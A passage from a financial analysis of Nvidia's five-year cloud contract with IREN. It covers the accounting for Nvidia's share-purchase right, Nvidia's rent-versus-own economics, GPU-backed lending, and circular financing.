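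IREN's shareholders gave up something valuable in May, and IREN has not said what it received specifically for granting Nvidia the right to buy shares. The right may have helped IREN win the cloud contract, get chips and technical support sooner, or reassure lenders and other customers. Granting it required no cash from IREN, and it costs shareholders little if the company does badly.

The right also does little to help IREN buy GPUs. At $67,000 each, the 600,000 GPUs needed for full vesting would cost about $40 billion, and Nvidia's $2.1 billion would cover about 5% of that. IREN has to install GPUs before Nvidia can buy the matching shares, so Nvidia's payment could fund later GPUs but not the ones that triggered the vesting.

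### How the right could reduce IREN's reported revenue

IREN reports under US accounting rules, and Nvidia is its customer as well as its supplier. Under the US revenue standard, ASC 606, a company that gives a customer something of value, such as cash, shares or rights to buy shares, generally has to treat it as a discount. If a company sells a service for $100 and gives the buyer warrants worth $10, it normally reports $90 of revenue, even though it receives $100 in cash.

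The company usually fixes the value of each warrant on the grant date, then adjusts the total for how many it expects to vest. The fall in IREN's share price since May would therefore not shrink the discount much, unless it made IREN expect to install fewer GPUs.

An exception applies if the customer provides a separate good or service in return. The company then records the equity as payment for that good or service, up to its fair value, instead of reducing revenue. IREN might argue that it granted the right in return for Nvidia's help with the 5-gigawatt partnership or for access to chips, and record a cost or an asset. It might also treat the right as part of a financing transaction, as the private placement wording suggests. The financing argument would be easier to make if Nvidia had paid a fair price for the right.

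How IREN accounts for the share right could greatly change the cloud contract's reported revenue. If IREN deducted the full $1.07 billion from the contract's revenue, that revenue would fall by 31%, from about $680 million a year to $466 million. If it deducted only the part that vests with the contract's own 24,000 or so GPUs, revenue would fall by about $43 million over five years, or 1.3%. The smaller deduction seems to reflect the economics better, because vesting depends on GPUs across all of IREN's campuses and most of them will serve other customers.

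By the same reasoning, the right lowers the price Nvidia is effectively paying. Subtracting its full May value would reduce the estimated $3.23 per GPU-hour to about $2.21, below the $2.78 that IREN expected from its other GPUs at the time. Subtracting only the contract's share of that value would reduce the estimate by 4 cents, to $3.19. Either reduction counts against the idea that Nvidia is overpaying.

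In its August results release, IREN did not list the right separately or explain how it was accounted for. Companies have to record some warrants as liabilities and revalue them every quarter, but IREN's "other liabilities" were only $62 million on June 30, far less than the right's estimated value. IREN therefore probably classes the right as equity, or had recorded only a small part of it by then.

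Any reduction in revenue from the cloud contract would first appear in 2027, once the service starts. It would not affect the $700 million of ARR that IREN quotes for the contract, because IREN's definition of ARR excludes such accounting adjustments.

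## Why Nvidia rents computers built from its own chips

Nvidia's researchers need large numbers of GPUs, and renting is one way to get them quickly. Unlike an ordinary customer, Nvidia also sells chips to IREN, and a long rental contract may help IREN buy more of them. Nvidia's disclosures about its research spending and other commitments give some idea of how much each reason matters.

### What Nvidia uses large clusters for

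Nvidia trains its own AI models and releases many of them openly, so other companies can download and adapt them. Nemotron is a family of language models. Cosmos models generate and predict video of physical scenes, which developers use to train robots and cars. GR00T models control humanoid robots. Nvidia (2026) said in its August quarterly filing that its cloud service agreements support research and development "of our open models" and of its software for autonomous vehicles.

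These models earn little directly, but they help sell chips. Nvidia said in a filing that it believes demand for open models "promotes use of our products worldwide", and warned that demand for its products could fall if developers ran such models mainly on competitors' hardware. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

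Chip development also takes a lot of computing. Engineers simulate a new chip before it goes into production, and some faults in hardware, networking and software appear only when thousands of GPUs work together. Nvidia does much of this work in data centers that it leases and equips itself. *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27* (Peddie, 2026) quotes its finance chief, Colette Kress, who in August 2026 listed uses ranging from "engineering, designing, and testing" chips and systems to developing driving software and open models.

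Nvidia's spending on this computing is growing fast. In the quarter to April 26, 2026, the last before the IREN deal, Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development, up 58% from a year earlier (Nvidia, 2026). In the following quarter it spent $7.05 billion, up from $4.29 billion a year earlier. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to a 127% rise in the cost of compute infrastructure and a 30% rise in pay and benefits.

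Those growth rates allow a rough estimate of the compute bill, which Nvidia does not publish. Let x be the compute spending in the earlier year's quarter, in billions of dollars, and suppose the rest of the research budget grew by 30%:

1.27x + 0.30 × (4.29 − x) = 2.76

This gives x of about 1.5, so by mid-2026 Nvidia was spending about $3.5 billion a quarter, or $14 billion a year, on research computing. That was half its research budget. The $680 million a year it will pay IREN is about 5% of the $14 billion. Nvidia could easily use 24,000 more GPUs, but that does not explain why it should get them from IREN.

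### From DGX Cloud to internal research

Nvidia first rented its own chips on a large scale to rent them out again. In 2023 it launched DGX Cloud, a service for businesses that wanted to train AI models. Large cloud companies, starting with Oracle, bought Nvidia's hardware and ran it in their data centers. Nvidia rented capacity from them, added its own software and support, and sold the result under its own name. This gave Nvidia a direct relationship with the people using its GPUs, but also made it a competitor of the cloud companies that bought them.

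Nvidia's own researchers can also use the rented machines, and by 2026 their work was the only purpose Nvidia gave for its cloud service agreements. In November 2025, Nvidia had said the agreements were for "our research and development efforts and DGX™ Cloud offerings". Its August 2026 description mentions open models and driving software but not DGX Cloud. The change in wording doesn't show how many GPUs moved from customers to researchers, or when, but it is consistent with the IREN contract, under which Nvidia's own staff will use the machines.

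In the quarter to July 26, 2026, Nvidia introduced another way to reach startups and businesses, through "AI cloud agreements" with selected neoclouds. The neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia commits to rent the capacity, typically for six years. The neocloud can take capacity back to sell to someone else at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers, or Nvidia's own researchers, use the machines. If certain conditions are met, Nvidia also gets a share of the revenue from those customers. The neocloud looks for customers and Nvidia pays for the capacity left over, whereas under DGX Cloud Nvidia rented GPUs and had to find the customers itself.

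### How much capacity Nvidia has agreed to rent

Nvidia's commitments under cloud service agreements doubled from $12.6 billion in July 2025 to $26.0 billion in October. By July 26, 2026, they had reached $29 billion. IREN's $3.4 billion contract equals 12% of that.

Nvidia reports the AI cloud agreements separately, and they came to another $36 billion. It also had $25 billion of leases that had not yet started, for data centers it will mostly use for its own engineering and testing. The table shows when the payments fall due. Nvidia's fiscal 2028 runs from February 2027 to January 2028.

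| Fiscal year | Cloud service agreements for research ($ billion) | AI cloud agreements ($ billion) | Leases for Nvidia's own data centers ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| 2029 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2030 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| 2031 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 2032 and later | 1 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 29 | 36 | 25 |

Nvidia does not list these commitments by supplier, so it is unclear whether the IREN contract belongs to the group Nvidia describes as research capacity or the one it describes as a way to help neoclouds expand. IREN signed in the same quarter that Nvidia introduced the AI cloud agreements, but its contract runs for five years instead of the typical six, and the companies have described it as serving Nvidia's internal research. IREN also counts the whole $3.4 billion in its backlog and has not mentioned any right to take the capacity back and sell it to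 others.

The payment schedule only just fits with the IREN contract being among Nvidia's research commitments. If the GPUs come into service evenly over the first half of 2027, about $0.8 billion of the $3.4 billion would fall in fiscal 2032 or later, and Nvidia's research commitments for that period round to $1 billion. The IREN contract would then make up most of that amount, and few of Nvidia's other research agreements would run past January 2031. The contract probably belongs with the research commitments, but a later filing could show otherwise.

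If it does belong there, IREN's contract would be almost half of the new agreements Nvidia signed between October 2025 and July 2026. The total rose by only $3 billion in those nine months, but Nvidia was also paying off older agreements at perhaps $6 billion a year, so it must have signed roughly $7–8 billion of new ones. The estimate could be well off if Nvidia cancelled agreements or moved some DGX Cloud capacity out of the total.

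The AI cloud agreements seem to have shrunk since July. Kress told investors in November that commitments tied to neoclouds totaled $32 billion at the end of October, according to DoNews' *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元*. She said they take effect only once the neoclouds get more financing. If the $32 billion covers the same agreements as the $36 billion, other customers may have taken some of the capacity, as Nvidia intended.

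### Renting compared with owning

Nvidia could have afforded to keep 24,000 GPUs and install them in a building of its own. The hardware and a new building for a project of this size would cost about $2.4 billion. In July 2026, Nvidia held $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, and its operations had brought in $74.4 billion in six months.

Nvidia can also borrow more cheaply than IREN. The average discount rate on Nvidia's leases, which approximates what it would pay to borrow, is 4.7%, whereas IREN reported interest of 6–9% on its GPU loans. When Nvidia rents, IREN borrows at the higher rate to buy the equipment and presumably tries to recover the interest in its price. Nvidia must therefore have a reason to rent other than cheaper financing.

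Speed is the most obvious possible reason. The halls at Childress already have power, so IREN can start service several months sooner than Nvidia could finish a new building, and perhaps years sooner if Nvidia first had to wait for a grid connection. Nvidia said many of its own data center leases will start only when construction finishes, and the last of them is due to begin in fiscal 2033.

Renting also gives Nvidia more flexibility. Some of its data center leases last 20 years, while the IREN contract lasts five, and afterward IREN has to find a use for the old GPUs. The GPUs will be a generation behind from the first day, since Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. Researchers training a model can often use the previous generation, but engineers testing new chips need the new ones, which helps explain why Nvidia does that testing in its own data centers.

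Needing staff to run the computers is a weaker reason for Nvidia to rent. Nvidia already runs large clusters and knows its own hardware better than IREN does. A managed service would save Nvidia's engineers some routine work, but they would have to explain their needs to IREN, which is still building its software team.

Nvidia also gives up sales when it keeps its chips. Its researchers would use 24,000 GPUs either way, but Nvidia receives the selling price, through Dell, only if IREN buys them. Losing that payment is a cost of owning the chips. A fair comparison between renting and owning therefore normally uses the hardware's market price rather than Nvidia's production costs, which take up only about 25 cents of each dollar of its revenue.

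The exception is if IREN would have filled the same halls with Nvidia GPUs for another customer, and Nvidia could have made 24,000 more for itself. Nvidia would then have sold one batch to IREN and kept the other at production cost. IREN might well have found another customer, given how quickly it sold its other capacity. But Nvidia reported supply constraints in August 2026, so it would probably have had to take the extra GPUs from sales to other customers.

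### An illustrative five-year cost

The calculation below estimates what it would cost Nvidia to own and run the capacity it is renting. It uses the $1.6 billion that IREN is paying for hardware and the $800 million estimated earlier for a new building. It assumes that the GPUs keep 10% of their value after five years, that the building lasts 20 years, and that running costs, including electricity, equal 20% of the annual rent. It also includes a 5% annual charge on the money tied up, which averages about $1.6 billion.

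| Cost of owning for five years | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Hardware, less resale value | 1.44 |
| Five years' use of the building | 0.20 |
| Electricity, staff, software and repairs | 0.68 |
| Cost of capital | 0.40 |
| Total | 2.72 |

Renting costs $3.4 billion, so on these assumptions Nvidia pays IREN about $0.7 billion more than it would spend on its own data center. That premium has to cover IREN's profit, its higher interest costs and the risk that the GPUs lose their value. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

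| Assumption | Five-year cost of owning ($ billion) | Extra cost of renting ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Capital costs 10% a year instead of 5% | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| GPUs are worth nothing after five years | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| GPUs keep 40% of their value | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Building has no use after five years | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia counts its own chips at production cost | 1.7 | 1.7 |

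The treatment of Nvidia's own chips makes the largest difference. That row assumes Nvidia's products account for $1.2 billion of the $1.6 billion hardware bill and cost $0.3 billion to make. It also assumes Nvidia has chips to spare, which makes renting look very expensive. The value of the building matters too. If capital cost 10% and Nvidia had no further use for the building, owning would cost about $3.6 billion and renting would be cheaper.

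These figures don't include the time Nvidia saves by renting. Suppose a year's use of the capacity is worth V billion dollars to Nvidia. Five years of renting are worth 5V − 3.4. Owning costs about $0.54 billion a year. If Nvidia's own data center opens d years into that period, owning is worth (5 − d) × (V − 0.54). With a one-year delay, renting is better only if V is above about 1.2, or 1.8 times the annual rent. With a two-year delay, V needs to be only about 0.9.

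The lower figure is close to what other customers were paying a few months later. At the rate in IREN's recent three-year contracts, the 40–48 IT megawatts Nvidia is probably getting would cost at least $0.8–1.0 billion a year. So renting makes financial sense if Nvidia would otherwise have had to find a site and wait about two years for power. If it had a site ready to build on, saving a few months would not justify the premium unless the research was unusually urgent.

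The share right was probably worth $500 million to $1 billion when IREN granted it, about as much as the premium. If Nvidia treated the two agreements as a single deal, it may have expected renting to cost no more than owning.

### Why Nvidia chose IREN

IREN had former mining halls that already had power, and such space is hard to buy in 2026. Most of its customers were moving toward liquid cooling, so there was probably less competition for these air-cooled halls. Nvidia is a natural customer for them because its engineers can adapt their software to whichever Nvidia servers are available.

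Other companies also had air-cooled data centers, including the large clouds that hosted DGX Cloud. Unlike those clouds, IREN does not design AI chips. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia, so they can run some of their own work on these chips instead of buying Nvidia's. Designing a competitive chip takes years and billions of dollars, which IREN, a loss-making company, cannot afford. IREN could buy GPUs from AMD, but its current plans depend on Nvidia.

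The large clouds are still Nvidia's biggest buyers. Amazon's cloud business plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, Peddie reported. But the rest of Nvidia's data center business is growing faster. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer. The second group's share rose from about 31% to 44% in a year.

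That figure overstates how far Nvidia has reduced its dependence on the largest companies, because those companies also rent from neoclouds. Even so, Microsoft gets Nvidia GPUs when it rents from IREN, whereas in its own data centers it can choose between Nvidia's chips and its own Maia chips.

### Why Nvidia wants neoclouds to grow

Nvidia has said that its sales depend on other companies' ability to build data centers. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, published before the IREN deal, it described the availability of data centers, energy and capital as "crucial" and warned that a shortage could reduce its revenue. By August 2026, Nvidia was saying that AI clouds and AI developers had plenty of demand but lacked the credit to sign long-term infrastructure contracts, while it expected the large cloud companies to keep securing sites on their own.

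Nvidia has made this problem more urgent by ordering so much from its own suppliers. Its supply commitments, mainly for memory and manufacturing capacity, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. It can cancel or adjust some of these orders. For the rest, it needs customers with enough money, electricity and space to take the finished systems.

Nvidia has responded with several kinds of help, including equity stakes and guarantees. The largest is a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Kress explained in November that the guarantee depends on progress with financing, land and power, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

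IREN's whole $1.6 billion hardware order connected with the contract equals less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter, and Nvidia would probably have sold the GPUs to somebody else otherwise. IREN would be valuable to Nvidia mainly as a future customer. Equipping the full 5 gigawatts in their partnership would cost roughly $100–130 billion, so a contract that made even a modest part of that spending more likely could pay for itself many times over.

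### A need for compute or support for a customer

Some of Nvidia's behavior would differ depending on whether it rents from IREN because it needs compute or because it has an interest in IREN's growth. The table compares the behavior expected in each case with what is known.

| | If Nvidia mainly needed compute | If Nvidia mainly wanted to help IREN | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | At or below the market | Above the market, or unusually generous terms | Estimated price is near the market; prepayment and exit terms are private |
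| Use of the GPUs | Busy with Nvidia's own work from the start | Partly idle, or passed on to other customers | Service has not started, and Nvidia does not report use by supplier |
| Timing | Follows Nvidia's research plans | Follows IREN's need for customers and loans | Signed while research computing was doubling, and 12 days before IREN ordered the hardware |
| Supplier | Any company that can deliver soon at a good price | A neocloud that buys Nvidia's chips and has room to expand | IREN fits both descriptions |

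Price is the easiest of these to estimate, but it is a poor test of whether Nvidia is supporting IREN. Nvidia could pay a market price and still be supporting IREN, because a five-year commitment from such a rich customer is useful to IREN at any reasonable price.

How much Nvidia uses the machines would be more informative, especially if rental prices fell. Companies seldom leave GPUs idle when they can rent them to others for more than they cost. If prices fell, Nvidia would keep using the machines if it needed the compute, but might leave them idle if it had signed mainly to help IREN. IREN will know how busy the GPUs are, but its revenue may not reflect it, since Nvidia probably has to pay either way.

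The timing fits both explanations. Nvidia's research spending was rising steeply in May, and IREN could deliver early in 2027. Nvidia also began its program of AI cloud agreements that quarter, and IREN was trying to arrange financing for the hardware.

The choice of supplier makes it slightly more likely that Nvidia meant to support IREN. When Nvidia bought the managed service, IREN did not yet own the software business meant to help deliver it. Nvidia also took a right to buy IREN shares that vests as IREN installs more Nvidia GPUs across its campuses. A customer interested only in 60 megawatts of computing would have little reason to ask for that vesting condition, though it might still have wanted the shares as a discount.

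Nvidia's need for compute is therefore enough to explain why it rents GPUs, but it explains less fully why it rented these from IREN on these terms. It would help most to know whether IREN may take the capacity back and sell it to a higher bidder. Nvidia grants that right under its AI cloud agreements, which it signs to help neoclouds expand. A customer counting on the machines for its own research would be unlikely to agree to it.

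## How the contract helps IREN borrow and buy chips

The cloud contract gives lenders a reliable source of repayment, which a loss-making company like IREN can't easily offer on its own. Lenders can make loans against the rent Nvidia has agreed to pay, and IREN can use the money to buy the GPUs. IREN has already borrowed this way to buy GPUs for its Microsoft contract. In early November 2026 it was still trying to arrange a similar loan for the Nvidia contract.

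### How GPU-backed debt works

GPU-backed debt is a loan secured on GPUs and on the customer contracts that will pay for them. GPUs alone are poor security because they lose value quickly, and a lender that seized them would need power, a building and engineers to earn anything from them. With a long contract, the lender knows who will pay, how much and for how long, so the customer's credit can matter more than the neocloud's.

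Once a creditworthy customer signs a contract, lenders agree to advance part of the cost of the GPUs, usually to a subsidiary that owns the machines and holds the contract. The neocloud draws the money as the server maker ships the equipment. After the customer accepts the service, its rent goes first to running costs, then to interest and repayments, and the neocloud keeps what is left. If the loan runs no longer than the contract, the rent can repay it before the neocloud has to find another customer.

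IREN's borrowing for the Microsoft contract followed this pattern. When it signed the contract in November 2025, IREN hoped to borrow $2.5 billion, or perhaps $3 billion, against the GPUs and the rent, according to BitcoinMiningStock. By February 2026, it had commitments for $3.6 billion at an interest rate below 6%, according to MarketBeat (2026). In August, IREN said the average rate was 6.0%, excluding fees.

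The loan covers about 62% of the $5.8 billion Dell order, and Microsoft's prepayment covers another 33%. IREN puts the combined share at 96%, so it has to find about $0.2 billion of the GPU cost elsewhere, and it also has to pay for the buildings, which are not part of that cost.

### What a customer's credit is worth

IREN also borrows to buy GPUs for customers without investment-grade credit ratings, which agencies give to borrowers they consider unlikely to default. The largest of these loans, led by the investment firms Blue Owl and PIMCO, is $2.4 billion for the air-cooled expansion at Mackenzie.

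| | Loan for Microsoft's GPUs | Loan for Mackenzie |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Interest rate | 6.0% (average) | 9.0% (fixed) |
| Loan as a share of GPU cost | About 62% | 90% |
| Loan and prepayments together | 96% | More than 100% |

The three-point difference in interest gives a rough estimate of what a customer's good credit is worth to IREN. Suppose IREN borrowed 90% of the $1.6 billion hardware cost for Nvidia's contract, or $1.44 billion, and repaid it in equal monthly installments over five years. It would pay about $230 million in interest at 6% and $353 million at 9%. A customer with credit as good as Microsoft's would save IREN about $123 million over the five years, or $25 million a year. The yearly saving is less than 4% of Nvidia's annual rent, or about 12 cents per GPU-hour.

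Differences between the two loans could make this estimate too high or too low. The Mackenzie lenders are financing a larger share of the GPU cost, which would raise the rate whoever the customers were. But those customers are paying part of their rent in advance, which makes the loan safer and should lower the rate. IREN arranged the loans about six months apart, and the $3.6 billion loan combines two types of debt. IREN may also pay a slightly higher rate with Nvidia as the customer than with Microsoft, which has the highest credit rating, AAA.

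A customer with weaker credit can make up for it by prepaying more. *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes Daniel Roberts as saying that lower-credit customers "tend to go hand in hand with higher pre-payments". Anthony Lewis, IREN's chief financial officer, said the company aims to cover 90% of GPU costs with loans and prepayments combined. If a customer prepaid half of a $1.6 billion hardware bill, IREN would need to borrow only 40% of it, or $640 million. Even at 9%, the interest over five years would be about $157 million, less than the $230 million on a 6% loan for a customer that prepaid nothing.

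So Nvidia's credit helps IREN most when the alternative is a customer with neither a strong rating nor much cash. Nvidia may be no cheaper to serve than a startup that has just raised billions from investors and can pay in advance. But lenders can count on Nvidia to keep paying in the later years of the contract, when a startup may have run out of money.

### How IREN is paying for Nvidia's GPUs

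IREN has ordered the hardware from Dell but had not announced a completed loan for it by its November results. Lewis called a loan for air-cooled GPUs at Childress a near-term priority, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). The contracts with Nvidia and an unnamed leading AI laboratory would support that loan.

IREN had loan commitments about three months after signing the Microsoft contract, but six months after signing the Nvidia contract, it was still working on the loan. IREN had $5.9 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of June and didn't expect to start the Nvidia service until 2027, so it could wait. The slower pace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lenders were reluctant.

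Nvidia had probably paid little or nothing in advance by the end of June. IREN's balance sheet then showed $1.84 billion of deferred revenue, which is money received for services not yet delivered. Microsoft's agreed prepayment is $1.94 billion, so the deferred revenue could include an Nvidia prepayment only if Microsoft still owed part of its own. Nvidia could have paid later, closer to when Dell shipped the equipment.

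IREN may therefore be paying Dell's first bills from its own cash, most of which came from selling shares and convertible notes, and planning to borrow against the GPUs afterward. In November it listed about $6 billion of GPUs not pledged to lenders among its possible sources of funding, and these may include the GPUs for Nvidia's contract. If so, the loan would replace cash IREN had already spent, and IREN could use the money to buy GPUs for other customers.

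### An example of rent against loan payments

This example assumes that IREN borrows $1.44 billion, that Nvidia prepays nothing and that all the GPUs are in service. Nvidia pays about $680 million a year. If direct costs are 15% of that, $578 million is left for the lenders and IREN. If the managed service raises direct costs to 25%, $510 million is left.

| Hypothetical loan | Yearly payments ($ million) | Left for IREN with 15% direct costs ($ million) | Left for IREN with 25% direct costs ($ million) |
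|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 6% | 334 | 244 | 176 |
| 5 years at 9% | 359 | 219 | 151 |
| 3 years at 6% | 526 | 52 | −16 |
| 3 years at 9% | 550 | 28 | −40 |

The length of the loan matters much more than the interest rate. The rent comfortably covers the payments over five years at either rate, but barely covers them over three years, and IREN might then have to add money of its own. The contract's five-year length may therefore help IREN more than the lower rate that Nvidia's credit brings.

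A loan of this size looks realistic compared with the $3.6 billion loan for Microsoft's GPUs. If IREN repays that loan over five years and credits Microsoft's prepayment evenly against its bills, the rent Microsoft still owes, minus direct costs, would be about 1.5 times the loan payments. In the five-year examples for Nvidia, the ratio is between 1.4 and 1.7.

### IREN's funding gap

In August 2026, IREN had $14 billion in cash, committed GPU loans and prepayments, and planned capital spending of $25–30 billion. By November it had cut the plan. It had spent about $5 billion in July–September and expected to spend another $15 billion by June 2027. 金融界 reported that Roberts blamed the state of financial markets and said IREN would not pursue growth at any cost.

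IREN had funding for $9 billion of the remaining $15 billion. The other $6 billion still depended on market conditions, as EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) noted on December 4.

The company's operations earn too little to fill that gap. In July–September its adjusted EBITDA was $66 million (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and several other costs), while its capital spending was about 75 times as much. In April–June its operations brought in $1.8 billion of cash, but almost all of that came from customers paying in advance.

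IREN has relied heavily on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Investors accept low interest because they could profit if the share price rises. IREN raised $6.3 billion this way in fiscal 2026. Its total debt reached $10.2 billion by the end of September, mostly in these notes, and most of it falls due in 2032 or later. If the share price stays low, investors will want cash instead of shares, and IREN would have to repay or refinance the notes just after Nvidia's contract ends.

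Selling shares has become expensive too. IREN's shares fell 17% on November 5, to $18.03, after Reuters reported that Microsoft was scrutinizing neocloud projects more closely, including IREN's. At that price, IREN would have to sell about 330 million new shares to raise $6 billion, compared with the 394 million outstanding after the August results.

This makes Nvidia's credit useful beyond the $25 million a year in interest. Microsoft and Nvidia are the investment-grade customers in IREN's backlog. Without Nvidia, any doubt about Microsoft's plans would affect nearly all of IREN's best collateral. A $1.44 billion loan backed by Nvidia's rent would equal about a quarter of the $6 billion gap, although IREN may already have counted some of that loan in its $9 billion of covered spending.

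In November, IREN listed $12–15 billion of possible funding that would not involve new shares or convertible notes. It would borrow this money against data centers, unpledged GPUs and customer contracts. One of its priorities is a loan on the Horizon buildings. Microsoft's payments under its contract would then have to support both that loan and the $3.6 billion GPU loan.

None of the listed sources was a loan or guarantee from Nvidia. As of its November results, IREN had not announced any of the "other support mechanisms" that Roberts mentioned in May.

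### If IREN delivers late

IREN would bear most of the immediate cost of a delay. It has to pay Dell whether or not Nvidia has accepted the service. Interest on a fully drawn $1.44 billion loan at 6% would add about $7 million a month, or $28 million a month including principal if repayments had started. Lenders would be safe as long as IREN could cover these payments from its other cash. Nvidia would have to wait for its computing capacity, but Dell would already have paid Nvidia for the chips or would owe it the money.

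The delay to IREN's $4 billion ARR target only partly indicates what would happen if IREN were late delivering to Nvidia. Roberts said IREN would pay no penalty and that the extra capital cost was negligible, but Microsoft had itself asked IREN to rework the network at Horizon 1. If IREN were late because of its own construction or staffing problems, Nvidia might be able to claim damages or cancel the contract.

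### If Nvidia leaves early or doesn't renew

If Nvidia left after two years, IREN would still owe about $915 million on the five-year loan at 6%. It would need to rent out the 24,000 GPUs for about $2.10–2.40 an hour each, assuming full use, to cover the loan payments and direct costs. Nvidia pays an estimated $3.23, so the price could fall by roughly a quarter to a third before IREN fell short. Any termination fee from Nvidia would reduce the price IREN needs.

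IREN could probably charge another customer more than Nvidia pays in the current market. Nvidia pays an estimated $11–17 million a year per IT megawatt. In July–September IREN signed five-year contracts at about $17 million, and it later signed one at $22 million. Roberts said most of the recent contracts were for air-cooled capacity at Childress, the same kind of space that Nvidia is renting. In February he had already said that large cloud companies and AI businesses were increasingly interested in air-cooled GPUs because IREN could install them sooner.

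However, Nvidia would have little reason to leave while the contract was cheaper than the alternatives. If the contract lets Nvidia leave, it would be more likely to do so after rental prices had fallen, when IREN would struggle to replace it.

Lenders also face the risk that a collapse in demand for GPUs would reduce Nvidia's income and the value of their collateral at the same time. Microsoft's contract carries less of this risk because Microsoft has large businesses that don't depend on GPU sales. Nvidia is still very unlikely to default, since its cash would cover its payments to IREN many times over. But a lender with many loans backed by GPUs may prefer a customer whose income depends less on GPU demand.

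If Nvidia didn't renew after five years, a lender with a five-year loan would already have its money back. IREN would be left with old GPUs and, in the five-year examples, $0.8–1.2 billion after loan payments. From that it would have to recover the $160 million of hardware cost that the loan didn't cover, and up to $800 million for converting the halls. The result ranges from a loss of about $0.2 billion to a profit of about $1.1 billion, before head office costs and tax. In the worse cases, IREN would need to keep earning money from the GPUs or the halls after Nvidia left.

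### What five-year-old GPUs might earn

Once the loan is repaid, old GPUs only have to earn more than they cost to run. If running costs stayed at 15–25% of Nvidia's current rent, IREN would need about 50–80 cents per GPU-hour at full use to cover them. At $2 an hour and 90% use, the 24,000 GPUs would bring in about $380 million a year, leaving $210–280 million after running costs. At $1 an hour and 70% use, they would bring in less than $150 million a year and might not be worth running.

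The value of old GPUs makes a large difference to IREN's expected returns. BitcoinMiningStock reports that IREN forecast an annual return of 25–30% on its own money, after borrowing, from the Microsoft contract, and that this could reach 50% if IREN borrowed more and the GPUs kept some value.

IREN responds to doubts about aging GPUs by saying that customers still want the older ones. Its best evidence is the H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. In November, IREN reported new H100 contracts at double the previous price. Lewis stressed that these were multi-year contracts, so the increase wasn't just a brief spike in short-term rents. He also expected shortages of memory and other parts to keep raising the price of new GPUs, which would make old ones more attractive.

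This is good evidence that GPUs can stay valuable beyond their first contract, but it comes from a period of severe shortage. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so even the oldest H100s were only about four years old. The machines at Childress will be five years old in 2032, and by then Nvidia and its competitors will have released several more generations of chips. IREN's own contracts also may not represent the wider rental market.

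IREN's other recent prices suggest that it expects rents to fall. After the September quarter, it signed a short-term contract at more than $40 million a year per IT megawatt, but accepted $22 million a year for five years. The five-year contract totals $110 million per megawatt. If the first year was worth $40 million, the other four were worth an average of $17.5 million each. IREN may have accepted some of that discount in return for guaranteed revenue and a customer that prepaid about 90% of the GPU cost. But if it were confident that rents would stay at $40 million, it would have little reason to lock in $22 million.

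## What circular financing means and how comparable deals work

In circular financing, a supplier provides money or credit that helps fund purchases of its own goods. Some of these deals are common in business, while others have ended in large losses. People also use the term for deals that only look circular, such as when two companies happen to buy from each other. Nvidia's agreements with other AI companies and two telecom cases from around 2000 help distinguish these kinds of deals.

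### What makes a deal circular

The supplier can provide cash, such as a loan or a share purchase, or credit that the customer can borrow against, such as a guarantee or a long-term promise to buy something. The financing is circular only if the customer uses that money or credit to buy the supplier's goods. A purchase still counts if it goes through a third company, as IREN's orders go through Dell.

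The word "helps" makes the definition hard to apply, because a neocloud that receives $2 billion from Nvidia can spend it on GPUs, buildings or interest, and nobody can trace which dollar paid for what. The best test is whether the customer would have bought less, or later, without the supplier's support. Outsiders can rarely know this, so they have to look for links between the money and the purchase. A loan secured on the supplier's promise to pay is a stronger link than an investment with no conditions.

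A circular deal can involve real demand and no deception. For example, a neocloud may use Nvidia's money to buy GPUs and then rent them to outside customers at a profit. The danger is that the supplier may lose the money it put in just as its sales fall.

According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report used the term "circular financing" to describe large technology companies and GPU designers supporting smaller companies' debt and often buying shares in them too. One form of support is a residual value guarantee, in which the GPU maker promises lenders that the chips will be worth at least a minimum amount later.

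### Similar arrangements

Vendor financing is the most familiar kind of circular financing. A supplier lends to a customer, invests in it or guarantees its debts so that the customer can buy the supplier's goods. Nvidia does this in a mild form by giving some customers longer to pay. Payment is normally due shortly after delivery, but Nvidia said in August 2026 that it had given some investment-grade customers between 90 days and a year. Circular financing also includes deals in which the supplier's money reaches the customer as payment for a service.

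Two-way trade is not circular if each company would have bought from the other anyway. An aircraft maker's staff may fly on an airline that uses its planes, but their fares do not fund the airline's aircraft purchases.

In a backstop, the supplier promises to pay for a customer's capacity if nobody else rents it. The supplier may never have to pay, but lenders can rely on the promise from the start.

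In a sale and leaseback, a company sells something it owns, often a building, and rents it back from the buyer. The company gets cash immediately and keeps using the asset. Nvidia's rentals look similar because it sells GPUs and then pays to use them.

Round-tripping means paired transactions with little purpose beyond letting one or both sides report revenue. It differs from ordinary two-way trade in its purpose, so the payments alone may not reveal it.

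| Arrangement | Who pays whom, and when | Who loses if outside demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor financing with a loan | The supplier lends at or before delivery, and the customer repays later | The supplier, if the customer can't repay |
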